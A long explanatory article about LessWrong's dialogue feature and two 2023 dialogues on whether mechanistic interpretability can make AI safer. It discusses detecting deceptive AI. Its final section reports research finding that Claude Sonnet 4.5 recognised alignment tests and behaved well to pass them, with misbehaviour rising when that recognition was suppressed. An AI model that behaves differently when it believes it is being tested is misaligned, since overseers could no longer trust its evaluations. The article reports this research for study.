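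Several statements were about choosing between research programmes. One was that "prosaic" alignment, which works with the kinds of AI systems people already build, is currently more important than agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Another was that a technique able to fully align GPT-4 would probably also work on the first AGI that could threaten humanity's existence.

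The most carefully worded statement was about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. According to the statement, ambitious work of this kind was quite unlikely to let researchers judge confidently, within ten years, whether an AI was only pretending to share their goals. Footnotes defined "quite unlikely" as a chance of failure above 90%, and "confidently" as a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning evidence ten times as probable under one answer as under the other. Two people who voted differently on this would know fairly precisely what they disagreed about, while people who voted differently on "'Agent' is an incoherent concept" would still have had to work that out.

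Other statements appeared in weaker and stronger versions. Voters could say whether AI agents built on language models were more than 20% likely to lead to AGI, and whether they were more than 80% likely to. Someone who accepted the first and rejected the second had put the probability roughly between 20% and 80% without writing anything.

One reader pointed out two flaws in the poll. Early statements had an unfair advantage because more people saw them, so the reader wanted Pace to collect all the statements before voting began. The reader also found it hard to ignore how other people had voted and asked for the votes to be hidden until afterwards. Hiding them would have made the results more reliable, and showing the names later would still have let people find opponents. Pace called the poll a quick mock-up. He was pleasantly surprised by how much interesting disagreement it had produced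 and was inclined to build a proper version.

It also led directly to offers. A user who was "vaguely" in favour of agent foundations asked to talk with people who were vaguely against it. Thomas Kwa replied that he was vaguely in favour too, but saw few directions where anyone could make progress. Seth Herd suspected that most of the useful work had already been done, though he thought some current discussions were overlooking it. Neither was quite the opponent the user had requested, but both raised the question of what useful work is left to do, which is a better question than whether agent foundations is good.

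### Dialogue matching

*New LessWrong feature* (2023) introduced dialogue matching, the team's most ambitious aid, as an experiment. A retreat organiser had once told the lead developer that the best part of an event is usually the small conversations between talks. A good organiser works out who should meet whom, and the developer wanted to see whether software could do this for many people at once.

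The process had four steps:

1. A user opened the matching page and ticked the names of people they might like to have a dialogue with. Nobody ticked could see this.
2. If two users ticked each other, the site told them that they had matched.
3. The site gave them a short form asking for topic ideas and preferences about format. Most of the topics it suggested came from Pace's poll.
4. It then created a draft dialogue that summarised their answers and suggested what to do next.

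At first a user could also match with themselves. The team promised to fix this, with the comment "No more monologues!"

To help people choose a partner, the page listed the authors they had upvoted most over the previous 18 months. It showed how much they had agreed or disagreed with each author, which topics the author commented on most often, and which of the author's posts they had read most recently.

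An author you often upvote but disagree with is a promising partner, because you respect the writing and have something to argue about. The developer wanted to look for such pairs, and for topics on which a user disagreed with someone they respected. The first version left users to spot these people themselves. It also gave the most prominence to writers they already liked, although the most useful critic of your view may be someone whose posts you have never upvoted.

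#### How much a name may reveal

Matching used data that users had created for other purposes. In *On data privacy*, a comment on the announcement, the developer considered any data that was already public acceptable to use. The team generally did not look at individual votes unless it suspected abuse. The developer wanted to decide case by case on uses that fell between public data and individual votes. For example, telling two users that they often upvoted each other seemed to reveal too much.

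A harder question was whether to show users some of the people who had already ticked them. This would produce more matches but reveal private information. The developer and a colleague tentatively decided it would be acceptable if seeing a name gave a user no more than "like a 5:1 update" towards believing that the person had ticked them.

A user's name should be at most five times as likely to appear if they have ticked you as if they have not. Suppose that one user in fifty has ticked you, so the odds for each user are 1 to 49. Seeing a name multiplies those odds by at most five, to 5 to 49, which raises the probability that the person ticked you from 2% to at most about 9%.

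The limit fails if the page picks new names each time it loads. If a name appears three times in a row, the odds that this person ticked you rise by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and the probability rises to about 72%. The developers knew about this and had sketched algorithms that would withstand repeated refreshing, but had not built them. The page would also need to limit what you could learn from a missing name, because if it always showed everyone who had ticked you, you could be sure that anyone missing had not.

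One commenter strongly opposed this way of thinking because it relies on the developers foreseeing every way to combine the information. The commenter cited several papers in which somebody had found a way that the data's owners had missed. In the best-known paper, researchers used public film ratings to identify people in a supposedly anonymous dataset of 500,000 Netflix subscribers. The commenter wanted LessWrong to use only public data or ask users for permission.

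The user jacobjacob replied for the team that the worst outcome was a skilled programmer finding out who had ticked them. He did not think a small team should spend its time preventing that when "the world is on fire". Another reply called the 5:1 rule simple enough for one person to check completely. It compared the decision to choosing software libraries, which may also have security flaws and which developers must judge case by case. The commenter answered that a website has to use libraries but can avoid exposing private data. The commenter accepted that this leak would probably do little harm, but expected that judging each case by feel would eventually go wrong.

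Another user soon reported an example. The site had notified them that someone new was interested in a dialogue, without giving a name. The matching page marked only one of the authors they had upvoted as recently active in matching. The user rarely voted, so the person who had ticked them was either that author or a stranger. The user thought this revealed far more than 5:1, and described how a script could check the page every minute and compare when activity changed with when notices arrived.

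The team had thought of the second problem and sent notices only once a week, which made the timing much less informative. It also pointed out that the page did not rank people higher for ticking the user, so whoever had done so could well be someone the user had hardly voted on. That reply is fair, but two displays that seemed harmless separately still revealed something together, as the first commenter had warned. The secret was only that somebody might like to talk, so the team was probably right not to spend much effort on the problem.

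#### Complaints about the design

The secrecy of matching annoyed some of the people it was supposed to help. One user avoided messaging a possible partner only because the notification might bother them. Matching still sent a notification, and made it worse "by refusing to say who sent it or why". The recipient could not reply and could only guess whom to tick.

The user faul_sname proposed an optional setting that would show people you had ticked them, even if they had not ticked you. This would have made the notices useful and answered most of the privacy objection, since only users who chose the setting would reveal their ticks. The team said it would be easy to build but was unsure how it would change the experience.

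A single tick was also too crude a measure of interest. Two users would have accepted almost any invitation that came with a topic, but ticked nobody because they had nothing particular to propose. One of them suggested three levels, "not interested", "interested" and "enthusiastic", with a match whenever both people were at least interested and one was enthusiastic. An enthusiastic person could then reach the many users who would accept an invitation but never send one. This system might also have helped a user who refused to message their top matches for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

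The most important complaint was about the order of the steps. Habryka had advised people to choose a topic before looking for a partner, but in matching, users chose a person first and were asked about topics only after both had agreed. One commenter suggested instead that users publicly list the topics that interested them, and that the page rank topics by interest and let people choose partners within each one. The commenter also wanted the form to ask about time zones, because people on opposite sides of the world would struggle to write together.

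Choosing a partner before a topic suits conversations between friends or admirers, who can usually find something to talk about. The commenter's design looks better for finding cruxes, because two people would begin with a claim they were known to disagree about. Pace's poll had already collected such claims and the names of people on each side.

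## Writing and publishing a dialogue

Two people who have agreed on a topic write their dialogue in a shared draft, which LessWrong modelled on Google Docs. They also have to decide whether to write at the same time, what kind of conversation to have, and when to let readers see it.

### The editor

The clearest instructions come from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that added LessWrong's feature in November 2023. According to *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* (2023), one person gives the dialogue a title and adds the other participants, who get a notification. Each participant drafts in a box labelled with their username and clicks "submit" to move the text into the dialogue above the boxes. Nothing is public at this stage, but participants can see each other type.

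When a participant edits someone else's turn, the edit appears as a suggestion that the other person can accept or reject. Participants can drag their own turns to a new position, but can only suggest moving someone else's.

These rules protect the wording of turns better than the order in which they were written. If Ana raises an objection and Ben drags his answer above it, he will seem to have anticipated the objection and she will seem to have ignored his answer. A dialogue is closer to a jointly edited article than to MIRI's timestamped logs. The EA Forum's own example, in which two people discuss whether to announce dialogues with a dialogue, is openly a re-creation of an earlier conversation.

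Any participant can publish a dialogue, and everyone in it then appears as a co-author. *Announcing Dialogues* therefore asks users to invite people only with their consent, and to agree on publication after a few rounds. One user published *Talking at niplav all according to keikaku* without niplav's consent or agreement, although niplav had written none of the "dialogue". The author wanted to address one person instead of a crowd, and to let niplav reply whenever convenient, but forgot that the post would appear on niplav's profile.

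The author was embarrassed and offered to move the text elsewhere. niplav didn't mind, because the two were on good terms, but thought that doing this without consent would usually go too far. A moderator left the post up, since removing niplav as co-author would also have removed niplav's ability to reply. A similar tool could avoid the problem by requiring every co-author to confirm before publication.

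### Changes by 2026

The rule about suggestions still applied in January 2026, when Davidad and Gabriel Alfour argued in *Dialogue* about whether AI language models have learned what it means to be good. Near the start, one offered the other full edit rights so that he wouldn't have to ask for edits.

LessWrong has since rebuilt its editor for ordinary posts. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), posts now save automatically as people type, and authors can let an AI agent comment on a draft or edit it. Existing drafts stay on the old editor. The announcement does not mention dialogues, and an early test version could not handle suggested edits to some special elements, so anyone starting a dialogue now may want to check that typing in a partner's turn still produces a suggestion.

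The announcement also requires authors to label text that an AI wrote or substantially edited, partly because an author may be unable to defend a sentence they didn't write. This is a particular problem in a dialogue, where a partner is likely to ask why the author is so confident.

The way to start a dialogue on LessWrong has changed more than once. At launch, users clicked a "New Dialogue" button in the user menu. By March 2024, they had to go to another person's profile, and later, according to a comment, to the Dialogues page instead. *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* (2026) describes that site's move to new software, so the EA Forum's 2023 instructions may also be out of date. In 2023, its users had to click "save as draft" before leaving or risk losing their work.

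### Writing together or in turns

Habryka had his best experiences when both people typed at once. He found that this made replies more responsive to the other person's uncertainties and confusions. Ana can start drafting an answer as soon as she gets the gist of what Ben is typing, as long as she lets him submit first. In a spoken conversation, she would have to interrupt him or wait.

Pairs who cannot find a time to write together can write over several days. Under the launch etiquette, participants should not leave a partner waiting more than a day without saying when they expect to reply or that they no longer want to finish.

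Slower writing also gives people time to work out how to present their positions more clearly. In *Better debates*, tsvibt (2023) points out that people who disagree often have different data, concepts and experiences. Some of that gap closes only when each of them has done this work. Debate then makes them spell out their evidence and reasoning, and tests their ideas against another fairly coherent view.

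Seeing a partner's draft is not always helpful. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued about whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable. They drafted each round at the same time, so Lawrence had not read the statement by Ben that appears just before each of his own. This works well for opening statements, because both people commit to a position before they can adjust it to the other's. It would have prevented the lopsided start to Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation. In later rounds, though, it keeps each person from answering what the other has just written.

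Mixing solo and live writing is probably the most promising way to find a crux. Ana and Ben could each write an opening statement alone, over a day or two, and then meet to type live.

### Debate, interview or joint inquiry

Ben and Lawrence drew their sides at random and spent about an hour and 45 minutes looking for the strongest arguments for them. They warned readers that the positions they argued for were not necessarily their own. Readers can learn good arguments from an exercise like this, but not what would change either person's mind.

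An interview is easier to arrange. One user in the launch thread offered to help people talk through their views by asking about anything unclear, so that they could publish their opinions without writing a full post. A good interviewer can find one person's crux by asking what would change their mind, but would also need an opinion of their own to find a double crux.

A joint inquiry suits people who are still confused. In *New LessWrong feature*, the lead developer of dialogue matching imagined someone with a half-formed worry about AI who was far from ready to give a talk on it but could still explore it with a friend.

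Davidad and Alfour combined these approaches. They planned to state their positions briefly, ask each other questions to find likely blind spots, and only then debate. They wanted the debate to make their disagreements more precise rather than resolve them, and hoped to finish with a list of these, such as predictions and concrete scenarios. This is close to a plan for finding cruxes, and asking questions before debating makes two people less likely to attack positions neither of them holds.

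A facilitator can help people stick to a plan, but there is little evidence for this. *Debate experiments at The Curve LessOnline and Manifest* describes two debates at The Curve, an AI conference. Daniel Kokotajlo debated Sayash Kapoor, and Dean Ball debated Gabriel Weil. The organiser moderated more firmly than usual and gave each debater blocks of time to control the discussion. Both debates took a long time to reach the substance, and the organiser rated them "okay but not great".

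Those were live events in front of an audience, so a written dialogue might go better, but dividing the time fairly did not get the debaters to the point sooner. A facilitator would probably help more by periodically writing a candidate crux into the document and waiting for both participants to answer yes or no. Soares came close to doing this in the first MIRI log.

### When to publish

Habryka advised people to publish after three or four substantial exchanges and then continue in public. This keeps the draft from becoming enormous and lets participants see how much readers like it before they spend more time on it. Readers can subscribe to new replies, and each reply puts the dialogue back in a "recent dialogues" section on the front page. Comments can also improve the rest of the dialogue. A reader of Habryka and Max H's dialogue suggested a better candidate for a crux than either of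 them had stated, which they could have taken up in a later turn.

The drawback of publishing early is that cruxes tend to appear late, as Yudkowsky's did in 2021. If he and Ngo had published after four exchanges, many readers would have left before either crux appeared, and both men would have had to make their concessions while readers followed along. Habryka's advice also fits badly with his reason for having no votes on individual replies, which was to stop people from writing for the audience. Publishing early to see whether readers like a conversation lets them influence how it continues.

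Staged publication seems best for interviews and explanations, where readers' questions show what is still unclear. Two people who disagree should probably make at least one full attempt to find a crux in private before they publish.

Participants also have to decide whether to keep talk about the conversation itself. The launch etiquette allows remarks such as "I've got dinner soon" and questions about changing the subject, and lets participants cut them later. Removing a partner's remarks requires the partner's approval. Davidad and Alfour cut nothing and did not correct typos.

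Their dialogue shows why some of this talk is worth keeping. Davidad had become more confident in his view after talking to language models about it. Alfour thought that such conversations can distort a person's judgement, but did not want to discuss this further in public. Davidad thought they should, because for many readers it would be "the main crux" of whether to listen to him at all.

Alfour replied that psychoanalysing someone who had been nicely answering his questions for 45 minutes might be "a bit much". They agreed to discuss how people in general should treat long conversations with language models instead. Writers can cut mentions of dinner from a dialogue, but a decision to avoid a subject is part of the argument. If they had cut this exchange, readers would have seen an odd turn towards abstract questions about knowledge, without learning that the two had deliberately avoided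 a more personal subject.

### Whether readers should score each turn

Readers can comment below a dialogue and vote on it as a whole, but not on single turns. Habryka wanted to keep karma out of the conversation itself. The organiser of the debates at The Curve similarly believed that debaters cannot admit where they are wrong if they have to think about how they look to an audience.

If Ben concedes that ten successful students would change his mind, and readers who dislike the course vote that turn down, he sees the score before he writes his next turn. This gives him a reason to take the concession back, or at least to make fewer concessions.

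One user nevertheless wanted votes on individual replies, because they thought dialogues earned too little karma for the work involved. Adding up the scores for each reply, as in a comment thread, might correct this. The user thought scores would also help readers find the best parts and decide whether to read the rest. Another user replied that their own dialogues had taken much less time than almost any of their posts. The first user looked at those dialogues, saw that they had more karma than the dialogues behind the complaint, and partly withdrew it.

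Scores would still help readers skip to the best parts, since many dialogues are long and have no headings. Votes can discourage a concession only if they arrive while the participants are still writing, so LessWrong could keep scoring closed until both people mark the dialogue as finished. The only remaining harm would be that participants might write with the eventual scores in mind.

Labels might work better than scores. According to *LessWrong Reacts*, users can attach labels to text, including "That's a crux" and "Not a crux". A reader's label describes the reader's beliefs, not the participants'. But if the participants, Ana and Ben, both put "That's a crux" on the same sentence, they have nearly marked a double crux, and anyone skimming the page can find it.

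### Chains and trees

A dialogue is a single chain of turns, although people who disagree usually have several arguments going at once. The commenter who raised this at launch wanted trees instead, in which a conversation can split into branches. Suppose Ana gives three reasons for funding the course again:

- at least ten of last year's thirty students now work on alignment;
- the course is cheaper than other ways of training researchers;
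- its two teachers will take other jobs if it misses a year.

Ben makes two objections to each of Ana's three reasons, and Ana has two answers to each objection, so a turn that covers everything grows from three points to six and then twelve. At 100 words a point, Ana's second turn would be 1,200 words long, so she probably won't write it. She will defend her points about the student numbers and the price and leave out the one about the teachers, even if her view depends on it.

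Something like this happened to Davidad and Alfour. In one turn, Alfour asked how to deal with abortion rights, eugenics and extreme concentrations of power. Davidad answered at length on abortion and eugenics but did not address power. In his next turn, Alfour responded only to those two answers.

In a tree, each of Ana's reasons would start its own branch. She could reply about the students today and the teachers next week. Until then, Ben's objection about the teachers would remain visibly unanswered at the end of its branch. One commenter had drawn such trees in a diagram program to settle arguments about a complicated feature, but thought only certain discussions needed them. Another said that friends they had invited to dialogues found the format unappealing without branches, and offered to write the code.

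A tree is awkward for replies that belong in two places. Suppose Ben points out that the field has too few mentors. That weakens the argument about students, because ten newcomers with nobody to supervise them may achieve little. It also weakens the argument about price, because the cost per useful researcher goes up. Ben has to write the reply twice or choose one branch.

A further commenter therefore suggested a directed acyclic graph, in which one reply can answer several earlier ones but the links never form a loop. The commenter still suspected that a flat thread with good quoting would work just as well. The person who had proposed trees then suggested a compromise, with one main branch and a few side branches that could reconnect to it and would be opened only if both participants agreed.

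The compromise seems right, because a tree saves every point without showing which ones matter. Ana and Ben would still have to write all twelve points, and readers would have to read them. Eli Tyre's question takes less work. Ben can ask Ana, for each reason, whether she would still fund the course if that reason were false. She can answer in three short replies, and they may then need only one branch. In the existing editor, they could get much the same result by numbering their points and dragging related turns together.

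### How dialogues go wrong

The easiest failure to spot is a dialogue whose last turn contains a question that nobody answers. Readers can't tell whether the partner conceded, lost interest or got busy, as with Russell at the end of the Facebook thread. One sentence explaining why the conversation stopped would be enough.

Parallel monologues are harder to notice because both people seem to be contributing. Their turns get longer, and each begins with a new point instead of an answer. A reader can test for this by skipping all of one person's turns. If the rest still reads like a complete essay, the skipped turns made little difference.

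Quoting the other person and briefly answering each sentence doesn't solve this. A LessWrong moderator once criticised that habit as mostly a way to score points, and suggested paraphrasing the other person's whole position before replying.

Shared jargon saves time when writing a dialogue but makes it harder to read. Davidad and Alfour argued about whether good is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would all arrive at. They shortened this idea to "NAG" and used other abbreviations, such as "CEV", without explaining them. One reader enjoyed the conversation but found it hard to follow fully.

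Readers who meet an unexplained abbreviation at least know that they are missing something. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* describes a worse case, in which experts use short, plain sentences that newcomers confidently misunderstand. When Alfour wrote that some parts of a personality are not "tethered to reality", Davidad thought he meant that they weren't limited by the person's own experiences. Alfour was actually referring to how directly a piece of information reflects an event in the world, and said so in his next turn. Many readers had probably made the same mistake, and a partner who answers within minutes can correct it for them too.

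The last common failure is to stop without a summary. Davidad and Alfour ended their dialogue without writing the list of disagreements they had planned. Davidad had asked what evidence might convince Alfour that good is a natural abstraction, and Alfour's answer included reliable solutions to coordination problems and to long-standing moral disputes such as abortion and euthanasia. That passage is the most important one for a reader looking for a crux, but it comes late in a very long page. Either of them could have suggested copying it to the top, since dialogues remain editable.

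## Dialogues on technical alignment research

In the autumn of 2023, LessWrong published two long conversations about whether researchers can understand the internals of a neural network well enough to make AI safer. The study of these internals is called interpretability.

A neural network is a very long sequence of simple calculations. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers used in those calculations, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. When the network runs, each of its small units, or *neurons*, outputs a number called its activation. Programmers don't choose the weights, so they can't say what the neurons are for. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse engineer the network, working from its neurons and circuits up to an algorithm that a person could follow. Many alignment researchers hoped this work would let them catch a deceptive AI, one that behaves well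 only while people are checking.

### Are networks simple inside?

*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023) is an edited transcript of a public debate between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq at LessWrong Community Weekend on 23 September, published about five weeks later. Segerie had recently published an essay attacking almost every argument that interpretability would make AI safer. Bushnaq worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The moderator, Mateusz, asked Segerie to start with his strongest argument and Bushnaq to respond.

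Segerie began with deception, which he thought interpretability could not yet detect. One plan, "enumerative safety", is to list every concept that a model represents and check that none is dangerous. A user in the launch thread of *Announcing Dialogues* had offered to discuss this plan because it "sounds kind of bonkers… but what if it isn't?" Segerie thought nobody had specified the plan well enough, and that similar attempts on image models had not quite worked. He also thought deception might be too diffuse to locate in any single part of a model. He preferred to monitor behaviour from outside. The Center for AI Safety had just published a way to do this without interpretability, by monitoring whether Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, was lying.

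Bushnaq agreed with most of Segerie's criticism of interpretability. He called most published work "very, very bad" and thought it had basically no practical use yet. But he believed that a good version was feasible and would not be especially difficult. The first exchange therefore narrowed the debate to whether interpretability could work in the future.

Bushnaq mainly objected that researchers started from neurons. He compared this to reverse engineering a laptop from a record of its transistors. Asking whether a particular transistor is "the Apple transistor" doesn't help, because programs don't divide up by transistor. An engineer would first look for a general way to translate transistor states into program code. The engineer could then distinguish the browser from the operating system and study each program's subroutines one at a time. Bushnaq expected a similar translation to exist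 for neural networks.

Segerie tried twice to restate this, and both times Bushnaq answered, "That's not quite how I would put it". Segerie had taken him to mean a high-level summary, but Bushnaq meant a description that matches the network's behaviour exactly and is still simpler than the network.

Segerie then brought up a paper he considered excellent. It examined how GPT-2, an early language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave the keys to". The paper described a circuit that accounts for much of this behaviour. The description was huge and still incomplete, although the task is only a choice between two names. Segerie took this as a bad sign for reverse engineering in general. Bushnaq thought the description was messy because the researchers had divided the model into the wrong parts. The only reverse engineering he would accept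 as probably right was Neel Nanda's account of a tiny network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock.

#### The argument from generalisation

Bushnaq's reason for expecting a tidy description went roughly like this:

1. Some networks have more weights than training examples, and still do well on examples that were not in their training data.
2. A function that fits its data and goes on fitting new data must be simple, in the sense of having a short description.
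3. So the algorithm inside such a network has a description shorter than its weights.
4. That description looks like an algorithm that someone could run step by step.

He called the last step a "leap of faith". For the others, he compared GPT-3 to a polynomial with 175 billion parameters fitted to text from the internet. The polynomial would do horribly on anything new, since it is basically a lookup table with almost nothing in it to compress. GPT-3 has as many parameters but can handle new text, so he reasoned that something simpler must be going on.

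Segerie objected that a chess program might have memorised what to do, as strong players memorise endgames, and that a list of memorised positions has no short description. Bushnaq agreed that parts of a network are probably like that. He thought those would be the easy parts, because researchers could treat them as a database and concentrate on how the rest of the algorithm uses it.

The mathematical support came from singular learning theory, which studies learning systems in which many settings of the parameters do the same thing. Statisticians often compare models using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

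BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter helps only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. Neural networks consistently do much better than this penalty implies. According to Bushnaq, this is because the derivation assumes that every parameter setting produces a different function.

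A model that predicts *y* = *abx* has two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the right answer is *y* = 6*x*, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fits perfectly, but so does *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, or any other point on the curve *ab* = 6. Because this curve is one-dimensional, the model has one spare dimension and counts as having 2 − 1 = 1 parameter. Bushnaq thought the solutions that training finds in large networks have so many spare dimensions that they are far simpler than the raw parameter count suggests.

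Segerie called this "one of the best arguments for the feasibility of interpretability" he had heard, and accepted it "to a reasonable extent". But he pointed out that it does not show that a human could understand the short description.

A description one hundredth as long as GPT-3's weights would still contain 1.75 billion numbers. Even short programs can be hard to understand. For example, the code that scrambles a password may fit on a page, but readers can't tell from it which password produced a given result.

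#### Where they parted

Segerie's other objection was practical. A programmer who finds a bug in a large and confusing code base can patch it, or can work out what that part should do and rewrite it. Segerie thought rewriting was easier. He would rather use language models to help write readable code that does what GPT-4 does than reverse-engineer GPT-4.

Bushnaq replied that people had already tried to write such programs by hand and had not really succeeded. The language models of 2023 mostly wrote code that a human programmer could have written. He said he would be very scared of relying on a model that could write GPT-3 from scratch, because it would be smarter than people. In his closing remarks, Segerie argued that this also applied to reverse engineering GPT-4.

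His reply works only if reverse engineering needs help from an AI smarter than people. Bushnaq had said that reverse engineering was within human ability and no harder than many scientific problems people had already solved. Segerie thought that even defining fuzzy everyday concepts accurately was probably beyond human ability. The best candidate for a crux is therefore whether people can reverse engineer a large language model without that help. Neither man was asked whether this would change his mind, and neither said that it would.

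The public format also limited the discussion. Both worried that understanding networks would help people build more powerful ones, and Bushnaq guessed that this was where they agreed most. When Segerie asked whether the method Bushnaq had in mind was modularity, Bushnaq said he was being deliberately vague. Segerie took him to mean that good interpretability research existed but was not public, and found this hard to believe. If Bushnaq's confidence rested partly on unpublished work, it was hard to test in a public conversation.

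They also disagreed about what interpretability was for. Bushnaq did not expect to find a "lying-to-me algorithm", since an AI could use the same social skills to lie or to get on well with people. He wanted to learn what a goal is, mathematically. For example, if an AI agent was told to make a T-shirt and tried to start a T-shirt business, he wanted to trace how the instruction and the model's circuitry produced that goal, and eventually to predict such goals. This would give theorists of agency real systems to test their ideas on.

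Segerie thought it fairly plausible that models have no single clear goal to find and could deceive people without one. He preferred to break work into small tasks and monitor each one, relying partly on the hypothesis that models will do most of their complex reasoning in English, where people can read it.

At the end, he said, "We didn't converge." Bushnaq had a long response ready, but they only had an hour. In a written dialogue, he could have added it the next day.

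### How much must an explanation cover?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used LessWrong's dialogue feature and was published on 1 December. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, were the sceptics. The fourth participant, Habryka, had doubts about recent progress in alignment but made a partial exception for interpretability.

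In the opening statements, the sceptics said they wanted to reach agreement on their core claims or find the crux of the disagreement. Nanda also wanted concrete cruxes, but was more interested in research projects that would help settle them, which he could give to the trainee researchers he was about to supervise.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought current interpretability work was far from useful and explained little of what models do. They knew of no convincing explanation of how it would detect deception or let people supervise a superhuman AI. They still considered it a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources. Nanda agreed that it was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. But he thought explaining an important part of a model could be enough, and that researchers had already found real structure, such as induction heads and a "French neuron".

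#### From 1% to 20% in a few messages

An attention head is a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to the current one. An *induction head* finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next. If a text mentions "Ana Ruiz" and later "Ana", the head raises the probability of "Ruiz".

One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* denied that induction heads exist, if the name is supposed to mean that this account explains their behaviour well. It might explain less than 1% of what they do. Nanda thought this "crazy low" and asked whether the sceptic meant a particular measurement:

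share explained = (*L*ₐ − *L*ᵢ) / (*L*ₐ − *L*₀)

*L* stands for loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *L*₀ is the loss with the head intact, *L*ₐ is the loss with the head's output replaced by its average, and *L*ᵢ is the loss with the head replaced by a few lines of code that do strict induction. If the three losses were 3.00, 3.50 and 3.42, the code would recover 0.08 of the 0.50 increase in loss, or 16%.

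The sceptic said the figure would be much higher than 1% on that measure, maybe 10–20%. Another participant said this fitted their experimental results. Most of the apparent disagreement had arisen because the participants had not defined what the percentage measured.

They still disagreed about what the figure meant. Nanda thought induction heads showed that models aren't an incomprehensible mess. The sceptics agreed that models have more structure than a random network but wanted a much higher standard. They made a similar point about the French neuron, which is active on French text. A model may have several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job, so "detects French" could be true of each one and still miss most of what it contributes.

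Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 that does *copy suppression*, which means lowering the probability of repeating a word already in the text. Three of his trainees had found that restricting the head to copy suppression kept 77% of its effect. With a more specific account of how it worked, the figure fell to 30–40%. The sceptics did not consider this a complete explanation, and suggested that safety might need "many nines of reliability".

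#### The 99% bar

The sceptics thought the right threshold for large models was about 99%, because simple models already predict text well. On a scale where 0 is a model that uses only how common each word is and 100 is GPT-4, one sceptic estimated that GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, would score about 98, but warned that the numbers needed checking. An explanation that scored 90 could then leave out everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-3.5 can't. If only the strongest models have dangerous abilities, researchers might explain 90% of a model without explaining anything that worries them.

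Nanda called this "a compelling point". He suggested measuring only the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but a sceptic replied that this changes the scale without establishing how high the score has to be. His better answer was that most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few important places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better at everything. If so, researchers might be able to study those places without explaining nearly everything else.

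Nanda said that whether current models look messy was probably not a crux for him, because the mess might come from *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. A better *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a long list of features, might separate them again. A sceptic accepted that this was coherent, but pointed out that it was a different argument, because Nanda could no longer cite the present results as evidence that the field was promising and would have to argue that somebody could fix superposition.

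The 99% threshold was close to a crux for Nanda. He wrote that if he were convinced that interpretability had to explain that much, he would be "notably less optimistic about it", because he expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways.

It was less clearly a crux for the other side. Greenblatt also listed ways interpretability might help without explaining 99%, along with his concerns about them, so a lower threshold alone would probably not have persuaded him. One commenter thought the most important cruxes were whether the list was complete and whether the concerns were sound.

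Another disagreement was about what accounted for the missing percentages. Nanda suspected that some of the loss came from clumsy experiments. For example, two heads may partly cancel each other out, so replacing one disrupts that balance even if the explanation of it is right. A sceptic saw no reason to blame the experiment when the explanation might just be wrong. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model to adjust to the replacement. If performance recovered, that would support his view.

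The sceptics also proposed that his trainees choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model and add it to the small one. The trainees would try to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance. This is a good test because nobody can pass it by explaining things that the small model already does.

LessWrong curated the dialogue, though the person who selected it was somewhat hesitant. The best points were scattered through the text, and few were developed enough to think through properly.

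### The dispute since 2023

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Exactly two years after the dialogue, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Two of the paper's authors, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, had done the copy-suppression work that Nanda cited to the sceptics.

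The team had made the autoencoders more accurate at reproducing activations, but Nanda and colleagues admitted they did not know how to interpret the improvement. Perfect accuracy would be fantastic but seemed highly unrealistic to them, and they could not say how much error was acceptable. The sceptics had asked a very similar question in 2023 about how high a score had to be.

They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now recommend "proxy tasks", measurable problems chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards safety.

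In the dialogue, Greenblatt and Shlegeris said that a research programme needs either a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful or some grounding in evidence, which is easiest to get by being useful for a task. Nanda suggested that "something here seems promising" might be a good enough reason to continue. His team has since moved most of the way to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's position on this. The team attributes the change to rapid AI progress and the field's record of successes and failures, and nothing shows that the dialogue caused it.

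Some readers then defended a view close to Nanda's earlier one. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their effects, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, wrote that "Most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for writing the post.

Nanda had already lowered his standard in public. In a July 2025 interview, he told Rob Wiblin that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, provided that other techniques filled the gaps. Researchers who met that standard would still miss about a fifth of what the model represents, so it would be useless for proving that a model contains nothing deceptive. In 2023, Nanda had thought they would need something like 99.9% for that.

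#### Using the inside of a model without explaining it

The team's leading example of useful work needed only a very partial understanding. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

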